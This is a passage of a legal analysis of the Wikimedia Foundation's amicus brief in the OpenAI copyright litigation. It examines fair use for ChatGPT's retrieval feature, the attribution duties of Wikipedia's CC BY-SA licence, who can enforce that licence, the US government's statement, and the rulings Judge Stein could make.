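OpenAI might argue that the excerpt, like the data in the cable company's buffer in Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings, doesn't last long enough to count legally as a copy. But a prompt holds the whole excerpt at once and keeps it at least until the model has finished answering, which may take much longer than the buffer's one second. The comparison is therefore doubtful, and it fails if OpenAI stores the prompt.

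Fair use is a better defence here. OpenAI cites Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata (2003), about property data that local tax assessors had entered into a copyrighted database program. A company wanted the data for estate agents, and the appeals court in Chicago said the company could copy the program's database if it had no other way to extract the facts. OpenAI also cites Sega v. Accolade, the case about copying a rival's software to study it. In both cases the copier needed the protected material only to reach something that copyright didn't protect.

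Publishers could answer that the facts in a news article are in plain view, so nobody has to extract them from protected material. This is true for a human reader, but software can't read a page without copying it. If the resulting answer is lawful, it would be odd to forbid the only practical way of producing it. The defence weakens when the answer borrows the article's expression, because putting the article in the prompt then serves to pass on its protected wording, not just its facts.

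The Foundation's argument that copying alone is not a use would also excuse copying a page into the prompt. A court that adopted this view would have to judge answers individually, or at least by type, rather than approve or condemn retrieval as a whole. The news plaintiffs' theory is easier to apply across millions of articles, but it would make a company liable for looking up a fact that it was free to state.

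### Does the user make the copy?

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity, whose AI search engine depends on retrieval, in the same New York court. In November 2025 Perplexity gave another answer to claims about outputs, arguing that when someone uses its search engine to extract copyrighted text, the user makes the copy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). It also said the publishers' examples came from "atypical usage".

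The argument comes from a rule that a direct infringer must have done something deliberate to cause the copying. Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings is also the Second Circuit's leading decision on this rule. The cable company let customers record programmes on its central servers, and the court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. Likewise, when a customer uses a company's photocopier, the customer makes the copy, not the company.

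A ChatGPT user does much less than someone recording a television programme. The person who asked about Helene chose only the subject. OpenAI's software wrote the search query, picked Wikipedia from the results and selected the excerpt, and its model generated the wording. The user may not have known that the article existed. It is therefore hard to say that the user made the copy, and even harder to say that the user copied the fetched page or made the prompt, since the user never sees either.

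The argument is stronger when a user names the work, for example by pasting in a link and asking for the full text, because the user has then chosen what to copy. The news plaintiffs list tools that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform for roughly this purpose, including "Bypass Paywall" and "Article Reader", which summarises paywalled articles from a link. Even then, OpenAI's system may produce the text, and the company can refuse such requests in a way that the owner of a photocopier can't.

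OpenAI's terms of use could weaken its defense if it blamed users, as Perplexity does. Ziff Davis alleges that the terms purport to transfer ownership of ChatGPT's outputs to users. In December 2025, Stein relied partly on that allegation when he let Ziff Davis claim that OpenAI distributes copies of its articles. A company that transfers ownership of an output seems to assume that it owned the output first. Stein also allowed a claim that OpenAI contributes to infringement by others, so blaming users would not necessarily end the case.

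Whether the user or OpenAI makes the copy matters greatly to the Foundation. A private person who asks one question has a better fair use defence than a company that answers millions, and Wikipedia's licence requires credit only from someone who shares the text. If the user makes the copy, OpenAI could reproduce a whole section of the Helene article without having to credit its editors, and the user wouldn't have to credit them either until they shared it.

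## What following a page's licence would require

CC BY-SA 4.0, the licence version Wikipedia uses, "does not apply" where fair use or another exception covers what someone is doing. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the licence, includes the same point in its plain-language summary, *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International*.

If Stein finds that ChatGPT's retrieval is fair use, the licence won't require OpenAI to credit Wikipedia's editors, even for answers that quote them. If he finds that it isn't, the licence's conditions will matter for answers that reproduce the editors' wording, though a short quotation may still be fair use.

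### Copying and sharing

The licence sets no conditions on private use. Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* gives the example of an office that translates a text for its own staff and has no obligations unless it shares the translation with others. OpenAI could therefore fetch the Helene article and put an excerpt into a prompt without crediting anyone. It would have to meet the licence's conditions only when it "shares" the text, which the licence defines as providing it "to the public".

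OpenAI could argue that an answer written for one user isn't public. In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings, the Second Circuit held that a cable company did not perform a programme publicly when it played a customer's own recording back to that customer. But in American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming television over the internet did perform publicly, even though it made a separate copy for each subscriber. Both cases concerned performance, not text, so neither settles the question. Aereo seems closer, because OpenAI offers the same service to anyone who signs up. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument, the licence would let ChatGPT reproduce whole sections of Wikipedia without credit, and the Foundation would gain nothing for its own pages from a ruling against fair use.

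Assuming that an answer does count as sharing, OpenAI would have to do the following:

- credit the authors in any reasonable way they ask for, and link to the article where practicable
- keep any copyright notice and warranty disclaimer that came with the text
- indicate whether it changed the text
- name the licence and link to it
- if it adapted the text, release the adaptation under the same licence, a later version or a compatible one, without adding restrictions

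Listing every author of an article with hundreds of editors would be impractical, so contributors agree under Wikipedia's terms of use that a link to the article is enough, since its history page lists them. Wikipedia adopted version 4.0 of its Creative Commons licence on June 7, 2023, according to The Signpost's *WMF Terms of Use now in force, new Creative Commons licensing* (2023). That was more than a year before Helene, so the storm's article has never been under an older version. Most Wikipedia text is also available under the GNU Free Documentation License, as Wikimedia's *License information* explains, but that licence is little use to a chatbot because anyone who distributes the text must include the whole licence.

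### An answer that quotes a paragraph

Suppose ChatGPT answers the question about Helene's damage in North Carolina by quoting a paragraph from Wikipedia and adding a sentence of its own. To comply with the licence, it would only need to include the line "From 'Hurricane Helene', Wikipedia, CC BY-SA 4.0", with links to the article and the licence. If it had altered the quoted wording, it would also have to say so. The added sentence would not have to be under Wikipedia's licence, because placing an unmodified passage beside other material does not normally create an adaptation.

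ChatGPT already links to its sources, which may be almost enough to comply with the licence. The licence allows credit "in any reasonable manner" and gives the example of a link to a page with the required information. Wikipedia articles name their licence at the bottom and link to it, so OpenAI could argue that its existing link meets every condition. But a user who sees a small link at the end of an answer may not realise that the paragraph came from Wikipedia, or that anyone may republish it. A court could reasonably expect quotation marks and the name of the licence.

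Creative Commons recommends giving the title, author, source and licence, and says that even AI systems that credit retrieved pages often leave some of this out. The Wikimedia Attribution Framework, Wikimedia's guidelines for companies that reuse its content, also recommends showing signs of reliability, such as the number of references and the date of the latest update. The licence doesn't require these, and Wikimedia staff acknowledge in a planning note that developers who want to include them have to assemble the information from many separate data services.

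Winning on fair use might change ChatGPT's answers very little where they quote text. The Foundation wants credit that brings readers back to Wikipedia, but the licence requires only reasonable credit, which a reader may ignore.

### An answer that closely paraphrases the article

If ChatGPT rewrote the article's section on North Carolina and stayed close enough to the original to need permission, the result would be "Adapted Material" under the licence. OpenAI would have to give the same credit, indicate that it changed the text, and offer the passage under CC BY-SA.

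The notice of changes is useful because models make mistakes. If ChatGPT got the death toll wrong while paraphrasing, crediting Wikipedia without this notice would make the error look like the editors' own. The licence also forbids reusers to imply that the authors endorse their use. Direct quotations can be wrong too. Creative Commons describes a retrieval method in which the model writes the supporting quotations itself, so the system can't fully guarantee that they match the source.

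Releasing the paraphrase under the same licence would be easy but might achieve little. The licence requires adapters to license the copyright in their own contributions. American law gives no copyright to text without a human author, and ERCIM News, a European computing research magazine, points out that nobody can put a Creative Commons licence on an output that has no copyright. OpenAI may therefore have no copyright to license in the wording its model added. Any of the editors' expression that survived would remain under Wikipedia's licence, because each new recipient automatically receives the original authors' offer of that licence.

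The ShareAlike condition exists so that people who build on free work also add to it. It matters less for a chatbot than for a publisher that hires people to rewrite Wikipedia, because a company with no copyright in its chatbot's additions has no rights to withhold. The ban on added restrictions would matter more. If a chatbot's terms of use barred people from, say, training a rival model on its answers, the company would have to lift that restriction for the adapted passage.

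The bigger difficulty is knowing when the licence's conditions apply. Judges disagree about when a paraphrase infringes, and a chatbot has to produce its answer in seconds. The safest course would be to label every answer that draws on Wikipedia's wording, including many that don't legally need a label. This would take little effort if Wikipedia were the only source.

### An answer that blends Wikipedia with a newspaper

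Most useful answers draw on several sources. Suppose ChatGPT writes a paragraph that combines close paraphrases of Wikipedia's account of the damage and a report from a newspaper that reserves all rights.

OpenAI could treat the answer as a paraphrase of Wikipedia if it took only facts from the newspaper, and would need only the newspaper's permission if it took only facts from Wikipedia. But if the answer contains protected expression from both, OpenAI would have to release the whole adaptation under CC BY-SA, which would let anyone republish and sell the newspaper's expression. OpenAI has no right to allow that, and few newspapers would agree to it. An ordinary deal to summarise a newspaper's articles probably wouldn't allow it either, so a company could pay the newspaper and credit Wikipedia in full but still break Wikipedia's licence.

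Creative Commons warns anyone choosing a ShareAlike licence that their work may be incompatible with other material people want to mix with it. The usual solution is to keep the sources separate. ChatGPT could give one passage from Wikipedia and another from the newspaper, each with its own credit, much as a teacher can include a ShareAlike photograph in a course without putting the whole course under that licence. It could also use only facts from at least one of the sources.

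Either solution would make Browse worse at combining sources, which is one of its main attractions. The conflict may be fairly rare, since an answer drawn from fifty pages is unlikely to keep much of any one page's wording. It is most likely when an answer relies heavily on two or three pages, as an answer about damage in a single state might.

### Publishers with no public licence

Most web pages carry no public licence, so an AI company would have to ask the owner for permission and usually pay. Under the Foundation's rule, an answer that reproduced a section of Wikipedia would need a line crediting the source, while a similar answer that reproduced a section of the Times would need a negotiated deal. AI companies would therefore have a reason to prefer Wikipedia and other openly licensed sites, particularly if they couldn't afford many deals.

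The disagreement between the Copyright Alliance and Sag over licensing markets concerns training. Retrieval is easier to license in one respect, because a developer can restrict its chatbot to sites that have agreed, whereas training requires enormous amounts of text. But a developer can't negotiate with a new site in the seconds between a question and its answer, so a chatbot that reproduced pages only from approved sites would have to leave out other sites' pages or take only facts from them.

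Small sites would gain a legal right, but many could not make money from it. If a blogger charges a fee for a summary of Hurricane Helene's damage, ChatGPT can usually find the same facts elsewhere. A local paper with the only detailed account of one county's losses is in a better position to charge, although OpenAI could still report the facts without paying. The large AI companies would probably make deals with large publishers first, since one contract with a newspaper group covers thousands of articles.

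Automatic payment might help. Creative Commons' *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) describes systems that charge machines for access to a site's content. The organisation cautiously supports such systems in *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl* (December 2025), because they could bring independent sites some income, prevent crawlers from knocking them offline, and keep open pages that would otherwise go behind paywalls. It also worries that the companies running these systems could become new gatekeepers, and that researchers and non-profits could lose access.

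Creative Commons wants pay-to-crawl systems to let sites set different terms for training, search indexing and retrieval, which fits the Foundation's approach. But these systems charge for access, so a site could collect a fee even if the chatbot took only a fact, which copyright law would let it use for free. Creative Commons therefore proposes that ignoring such a system should not by itself make an otherwise lawful use illegal.

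Following a page's licence would be harder for small AI developers, such as start-ups and university groups, than for OpenAI, which can spread the costs over more than a billion users. A developer would need permissions, software to work out which licence applies to each page, and a way to check how closely an answer follows its source. The licence is not always easy to identify. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) points out that a single page can contain one person's text, another's comments and a third's images, and that a developer may know nothing about them except the web address.

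The cheapest option for a small developer would be to build a chatbot that states facts in its own words and links to the pages it used. The Foundation's rule would allow this, so the rule would burden small developers less than one requiring permission for every page they fetch. Publishers, large or small, would also earn less from the rule as a result.

### Who could sue over Wikipedia's text

The Foundation could not bring an ordinary copyright suit over most of Wikipedia, because the people who wrote the articles own them. According to Wikipedia's copyright page, it is "pointless" to ask the Foundation for permission to reproduce an article. The Foundation does control the Wikipedia name and logo, which are trademarks, so a company would need its permission to display the logo beside a chatbot's credit to Wikipedia.

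American law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement. A Wikipedia editor could sue over text she had written, but she would first have to find the copying, which is hard because chatbot answers are private. She would then have to show which words were hers in an article that many people had edited. If she wrote in the United States, she would also generally have to register her copyright before suing, and she could claim statutory damages only if she had registered early enough. Otherwise she would have to prove the company's profits from the copying or her own loss, which would be close to nothing because she gave the text away.

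The remedy for breaking an open licence depends on whether it is copyright infringement or only breach of contract. In a contract case, a court would usually award money for the loss, which is of little use to an author who charged nothing. In an infringement case, it could also order the copying to stop.

The leading case is Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). Robert Jacobsen published free model-train control software under the Artistic License, an open-source licence. Matthew Katzer used some of it in a commercial product without describing his changes or including the licence information, according to Stanford CIS (2008), Stanford's internet law centre. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction.

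Proskauer's *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008) explains that the issue on appeal was whether the terms were conditions of the permission to copy or merely promises. Someone who breaks a condition copies without permission and therefore infringes copyright, whereas breaking a promise only breaches an agreement. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the terms were conditions. Creative Commons' *THE "IP" Court Supports Enforceability of CC Licenses* (2008) welcomed the ruling as applying to its own licences, and CC BY-SA 4.0 calls its requirements conditions.

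Jacobsen does not bind Stein, because the Federal Circuit was applying the law of the Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast. His own appeals court, the Second Circuit, reached a result less helpful to licensors in Graham v. James (1998), where a publisher had left a programmer's credit off his software and stopped paying royalties. The court treated the duties to give credit and pay royalties as promises, partly because New York law presumes that unclear terms are promises rather than conditions. That agreement was oral, whereas CC BY-SA sets out its conditions in writing, so I think a New York court would probably follow Jacobsen.

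Even an author who proves infringement may not get an order to stop it. When Jacobsen's case went back to the trial court, the judge again refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not offered evidence of actual harm. The two men settled in 2010, with Katzer agreeing to pay $100,000. A Wikipedia editor seeking an injunction would likewise have to show how a missing credit in a chatbot's answer had harmed her.

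A company that breaks the licence loses its permission automatically, but gets it back if it corrects the violation within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI could add the missing credit to new answers fairly easily. Correcting old ones would be harder, although OpenAI stores many conversations and could in principle add a notice to them. Even after a correction, the author could still sue over the earlier violation.

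Creative Commons encourages this leniency. In its enforcement principles, it makes compliance the main goal and advises authors to sue sparingly, because people who fear large penalties for small mistakes will avoid free material altogether. It accepts damages against a company that repeatedly ignores the terms or profits from misuse. Wikipedia's volunteers are mostly lenient already, and keep template letters to send to people who reuse articles without credit.

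Contract law might offer another way to enforce the licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, sued the television maker Vizio as a user entitled to the benefits of an open-source licence, rather than as the owner of the code. If that approach worked for Wikipedia, the Foundation or even a reader might be able to sue. But CC BY-SA leaves open whether it is a contract, and a court might decide that federal copyright law displaces a contract claim.

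The Foundation's more practical power is over access. It can limit the traffic of a company that ignores the licence, or write credit requirements into its Wikimedia Enterprise contracts. In its slides on bot traffic, the Foundation maintains that reusers must follow the content licences however they get articles, including by scraping or downloading bulk copies.

### What Creative Commons advises

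Creative Commons published *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* on September 3, 2026, after reviewing its advice in light of AI. The advice has barely changed. Creative Commons still recommends that authors choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals, because a stricter one may limit human readers without stopping AI companies. According to its *CC License Guidance*, the only way to guarantee that no AI system uses a work is not to share it.

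For training, an earlier Creative Commons primer suggests crediting the source of the dataset with a link. For retrieval, it describes crediting the particular work behind an answer as "ideal". The same information may have appeared on thousands of training pages, so it is hard to tell which one shaped a sentence, whereas a chatbot that has just fetched a page has its address. This practical difference supports the Foundation's decision to press for credit in retrieval, although part of an answer may still come from training.

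Szkalej and Senftleben, copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, argue in *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* that the open-licence movement has to choose between two approaches. It can accept that copyright exceptions take priority over licence terms, which gives AI developers wide freedom to train but leaves ShareAlike with little effect. Or it can reserve its rights where the law allows, as in the European Union, and permit training only if developers pass the ShareAlike terms on to everyone who uses their models. By accepting that training is likely fair use, the Foundation has in effect chosen the first approach for the United States.

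Creative Commons has also declined to rewrite its licences. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that the licences deliberately control nothing beyond copyright, and that the Creative Commons community is divided, with some members regarding any wider control over AI as a betrayal. The organisation is instead building separate tools called CC Signals. These began as a way for authors to state how AI developers should treat their work, but the people the organisation consulted replied that preferences without enforcement would not shift power.

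The organisation has since widened the project. *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026), an article on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that it plans to define good practice for crediting sources in AI, promote narrow opt-outs, and build a tool that lets collections set conditions on access. The article objects that the signals are requests that nobody is legally bound to meet. That is a serious weakness if a company doesn't want to comply. But a request can cover answers that copyright does not, including the many in which ChatGPT takes only a fact from Wikipedia. Scholars cite their sources for facts as well as for wording, mostly because their profession expects it.

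## How the brief compares with the others, and what the judge can do with it

Whether OpenAI ever has to follow Wikipedia's licence depends first on Stein. Hendrix reports that Stein approved 56 amicus briefs on November 6, 2026, including the Foundation's. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, thinks this is probably a record. Stein limited each brief to 6,000 words, so together they could run to 336,000 words.

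Earlier counts were slightly lower. Albanese counted 52 briefs at the end of October, with 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for OpenAI and Microsoft and eight neutral. The Copyright Alliance also counted 52. Its staff writer Harfield (2026) reported in *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners* that most of them backed the plaintiffs, but by Albanese's count exactly half did. Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief himself, counted 52 one week and 51 the next on his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

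The early counts were probably low because so many requests came at once. Dozens of people and groups asked Stein for permission to file between October 28 and 30, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A count of those three days would also miss earlier briefs, such as the writer Kevin Kelly's, which has a lower docket number than the brief the news plaintiffs filed on October 23. Joint briefs also make counting harder, since the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and the Consumer Technology Association share one. Albanese's split leaves out four of the 56 briefs, but those four could not give either side a large lead.

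Both sides have supporters from outside their own industries. Library associations, which share many of the Foundation's aims, support OpenAI outright. AI companies are divided. PayAuthors reports that the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway back OpenAI, while some AI start-ups side with the authors and publishers.

### The US government's statement

The U.S. Department of Justice gave Stein its views on September 1 in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). A federal statute lets the department speak for the government in any pending suit, so it did not need Stein's permission to file, and its statement is not one of the 56 briefs. According to Lowenstein Sandler, it appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases.

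The department divides OpenAI's conduct into collecting works, training on them and producing outputs. It says each stage may raise its own copyright questions, but addresses only training. To support this division, it relies on the Supreme Court's statement in Warhol that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. It also cites Sony v. Universal (1984), in which the Court allowed people to record television programmes to watch at home but warned that selling the recordings might be different. It adds that the Second Circuit, in the Google case, separately examined the search function, the snippets and the copies Google gave to libraries, although the court approved all three.

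The department agrees with OpenAI that learning patterns from articles serves a different purpose from publishing them for readers. It argues that training cannot replace an article in the market because it shows the public nothing. It adds that a "tiny sliver" of outputs that reproduce articles would not justify a remedy that shut down training, or even outputs in general.

The department also rejects market dilution, arguing that a new article or novel that copies no protected expression cannot cause the kind of harm copyright law recognises, even if it competes with the originals. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that by Judge Chhabria's logic in the Meta case, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. The example is a good illustration of how authors have always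 learned, but it doesn't answer Chhabria's point about scale, because a model can produce books far faster than Didion could.

The authors have since lost some of their evidence for dilution. In October Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones, along with an expert report based on it. OpenAI had accused the researcher who wrote the study of not disclosing a funding conflict. The researcher denies this, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request to strike the evidence, Albanese reports.

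Much of the department's case is about policy. It warns that requiring licences would weaken national security and leave the market to the few companies that can afford them. The fees would go disproportionately to long-established publishers, which own the most articles. Its concern about small developers resembles the Foundation's, but it has little sympathy for publishers and does not share the Foundation's worry that the web will become closed.

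According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the news plaintiffs asked Stein to give the government's view "little weight", which he is free to do. Sag agrees with most of the statement, but he would be surprised if a court cited national security as a reason to read the fair use statute one way. He thinks such concerns could still influence judges "below the surface".

Stein may also hear a different view from the Copyright Office. The Justice Department calls the Office's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and says courts owe it no deference. The Trump administration has tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, but on June 30 the Supreme Court left her in place while she challenges her removal. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the Office may therefore still publish a final version of its more cautious report.

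### What the government's argument means for retrieval

The Justice Department does not discuss retrieval. It concedes only that an output may not be transformative if a model "reconstructs and disseminates" an original work, and that courts can assess outputs case by case.

Its argument about purpose is hard to apply to Browse. If training is transformative because OpenAI isn't using articles to educate readers directly, then fetching an article to tell a reader what happened is harder to defend as transformative. But its argument about market harm helps OpenAI defend any answer that restates the facts in new words. Together, the two arguments would let ChatGPT summarise a page but put OpenAI at legal risk when ChatGPT reproduces one, which is close to what the Foundation wants.

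A footnote in the U.S. Department of Justice's statement may also help publishers. The department says publishers can sell AI developers access to real-time and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use, and that some already do. It was arguing that publishers could still earn money if they lost on training. But a chatbot needs this material to answer questions about today's news, so publishers could cite the footnote as evidence of the retrieval market that they say OpenAI is harming.

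The department's statement is less useful to the Foundation on scraping. Sag reads the department as treating data collection as part of training. That fits the department's argument as a whole, but the department also describes collection as a separate stage and never says that copying at that stage is not a use. Lowenstein Sandler reads the statement as leaving acquisition to be addressed separately. Stein could follow everything the department says about training and still hold OpenAI liable for downloading pirated books.

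Sag thinks the department's separation of training from outputs is "too categorical". He imagines a company that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and sells a system that reliably produces close imitations of them. He argues that it would be artificial to ignore those imitations when deciding why the company copied the books. He would analyse training and outputs separately, but would let a court consider how a developer handles outputs when it assesses the training.

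This objection weakens the Foundation's position less than the government's. If a model reproduces a novel without looking it up, the output is evidence of what the model retained from training. But when ChatGPT copies three paragraphs from a page it has just fetched, the wording probably came from that page, so the answer is little evidence of how OpenAI trained the model. Retrieval is therefore easier to separate from training than outputs in general are.

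### Briefs for neither party

Some briefs filed in support of neither party still favour one side. Sag's brief argues that training is highly transformative and that the plaintiffs' alleged harms are largely unsupported. The Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, said they were not advocating any outcome. But as Hendrix points out, their argument that licences for AI training are workable favours the plaintiffs. The Institute for Intellectual Property and Social Justice, the venture capitalist Michael Moritz, and the law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman also supported neither party.

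The Foundation's brief fits the description better than some of these. It also gives retrieval a prominent place, which several of the other filings do not. The headings in the Copyright Alliance's brief cover training, licences, older cases and pirated sources, but not retrieval, and the brief cites the TVEyes decision only when discussing older cases. Sag's brief has no heading on retrieval either.

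On OpenAI's side, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that developers do not copy works "to be consumed or distributed" but to analyse them. This defends training, but it is harder to apply when a chatbot fetches a page to pass on its contents. Publishers' groups such as the Association of American Publishers argue that licensing is practical. That argument would apply at least as well to retrieval, where a company can choose which sites to use.

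The main positions compare as follows.

| Who | Scraping | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Foundation | Not a "use" in itself | Likely fair use | Likely not fair use when answers reproduce pages |
| News plaintiffs | A separate wrong | Not fair use | Not fair use, and no implied licence |
| OpenAI | Part of the use it serves | Fair use | Fair use, or covered by an implied licence |
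| US government | Left open | Fair use | Not discussed; courts should judge outputs separately |
| Copyright Alliance | Knowing use of pirated sources weighs heavily against fair use | Not transformative | No section on it |
| Sag | Not a distinct use, but relevant to market harm | Highly transformative | No section on it |

The Foundation's complaint that the parties neglect retrieval is doubtful, but it would be a fair criticism of several of the outsiders who advised Stein.

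### How OpenAI and the press responded

On October 30, the day the Foundation announced its brief, OpenAI published a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone", in which it quoted 20 filings that favour fair use for training and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Although the Foundation agrees with OpenAI about training, its brief was not among the 20, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

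OpenAI described the quotations as a selection, and it had no obligation to include anyone. It most likely left out the Foundation's brief because the brief also argues against Browse. Anyone who followed up a quotation about training would have found an argument that one of ChatGPT's main features probably infringes copyright. The Foundation's neutrality and the timing of its brief don't explain the omission, because OpenAI quoted Sag, who also supported neither party and filed on the same day.

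OpenAI can quote the Foundation's brief on training, and the publishers can quote it on retrieval. Each would have to explain why Stein should trust the Foundation on one question and not the other.

The Foundation's brief is moderate as a whole, and press coverage emphasised this. *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026) reported the Foundation's warning that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web, and The A.V. Club wrote that Wikipedia had chosen "the middle ground". On scraping, however, the Foundation goes further than most of OpenAI's defenders.

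### How much weight the brief carries

The Foundation acknowledged in its motion, which Rijo quotes, that a trial judge has "broad discretion" over whether to accept an amicus brief. After accepting one, Stein can adopt its reasoning, cite it for a single point or never mention it.

Courts usually decline to decide a case on a ground that only an amicus has raised. The court can still consider the Foundation's arguments on training and retrieval, because the parties already dispute whether each is fair use. OpenAI has good reason to welcome the Foundation's argument that scraping is not a use, but unless OpenAI adopts it, Judge Stein can set it aside and ask only whether the copying was fair.

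The brief may be most useful to Stein if he is already inclined to rule for OpenAI on training and against it on Browse. OpenAI can warn that a ruling against Browse would damage the open web, and publishers can give a similar warning about a ruling for training. Wikimedia depends on both open copying and a supply of published sources, so it is well placed to say that a divided ruling would cause neither harm. Stein would still need to find the legal reasons for that ruling in the statute and the Second Circuit's decisions.

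### What Stein can decide

Under the federal rules, a judge can grant summary judgment on part of a claim or defence. Stein could therefore hold that training is fair use and retrieval is not, as the Foundation wants, or that both are.

To hold OpenAI liable for retrieval without a trial, Stein would have to do more than deny its motion. He would need a motion from the news plaintiffs, or would have to give OpenAI notice that he was considering such a ruling and time to respond. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Stein told the news plaintiffs in November that they had until the 25th to request summary judgment on grounding and outputs against OpenAI as well as Microsoft. OpenAI's opposition would then be due on December 11 and any reply on December 18.

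If they met the deadline, Stein could rule for either side on OpenAI's retrieval. If they missed it, he could still rule for OpenAI on Browse or let the dispute go to trial, and he could rule on Microsoft's products separately.

A trial on retrieval looks more likely than a win for either side without one, at least for part of Browse. The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT reduces visits to news sites, how much of an article's expression its answers take, and what the publishers' failure to block it meant. If those disagreements are genuine and could change the result, Stein can't resolve them without a trial. A jury would decide the disputed facts, and the judge would decide whether those facts amounted to fair use, because the Supreme Court held in Google v. Oracle that fair use is mostly a question of law.

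The facts about training are less disputed, since both sides roughly agree on how OpenAI trained its models and how rarely the models repeat articles. The arguments about licensing and dilution could still prevent a ruling for OpenAI, but they depend more on which harms count legally than on the facts.

Stein could also avoid the broadest questions. Some options would be:

- finding that particular ChatGPT answers took only facts, so that OpenAI needs no fair use defence for those answers
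- treating the short snippets from Bing differently from fetched pages
- rejecting or accepting the implied licence for the months before each publisher blocked Browse
- ruling against OpenAI over the books it downloaded from Library Genesis, while leaving training for trial

Any of these might be sensible in a case this large, but the Foundation would learn little from them. For example, a ruling that some answers took only facts would not settle whether ChatGPT must credit Wikipedia when an answer takes more than facts.

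### The timetable and an appeal

In March, Stein agreed to give the parties until November 6 to file their last briefs but set no hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). In late November, the blog still listed no argument date or ruling. If the news plaintiffs did file against OpenAI, the extra briefs will leave the retrieval question open until at least December 18, so a decision on it this year is unlikely.

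Other publishers are waiting for the result. *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that in April Stein paused suits against OpenAI by Encyclopaedia Britannica and the media data company Gracenote until he decides the summary judgment motions. Britannica is the plaintiff most like Wikipedia, though it sells its content and Wikipedia's is free. USA Today has since sued OpenAI, making the same three claims that remain in the Times suit.

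The consolidation covers only the stages before trial, so suits that began outside New York would normally return to their original courts for trial unless the parties agreed otherwise. Different juries could then reach different conclusions about similar uses of Browse.

A party can usually appeal only when its whole suit is over. If Stein found training fair but sent retrieval to trial, the publishers might have to wait for the trial to end before challenging the ruling on training. An early appeal on an important legal question needs permission from both the trial judge and the appeals court. Ross Intelligence appealed this way to the Third Circuit in its dispute with Thomson Reuters, and LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025) describes the amicus briefs filed in support of each side. The Third Circuit ruled about a year and a half after the trial judge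 did.

The Foundation can't appeal because it is not a party, but it could ask to file another amicus brief. The Second Circuit would not have to defer to Stein on the legal questions, and could explain how far its Google decision protects a model that writes text, how much of that decision still holds after Warhol, and whether acquiring a work is a separate use. Its answers would bind trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. If they conflicted with the Third Circuit's decision in the Ross case, or with a later ruling from the Ninth Circuit in California, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up AI training. Retrieval might come up only years later, in a separate appeal.
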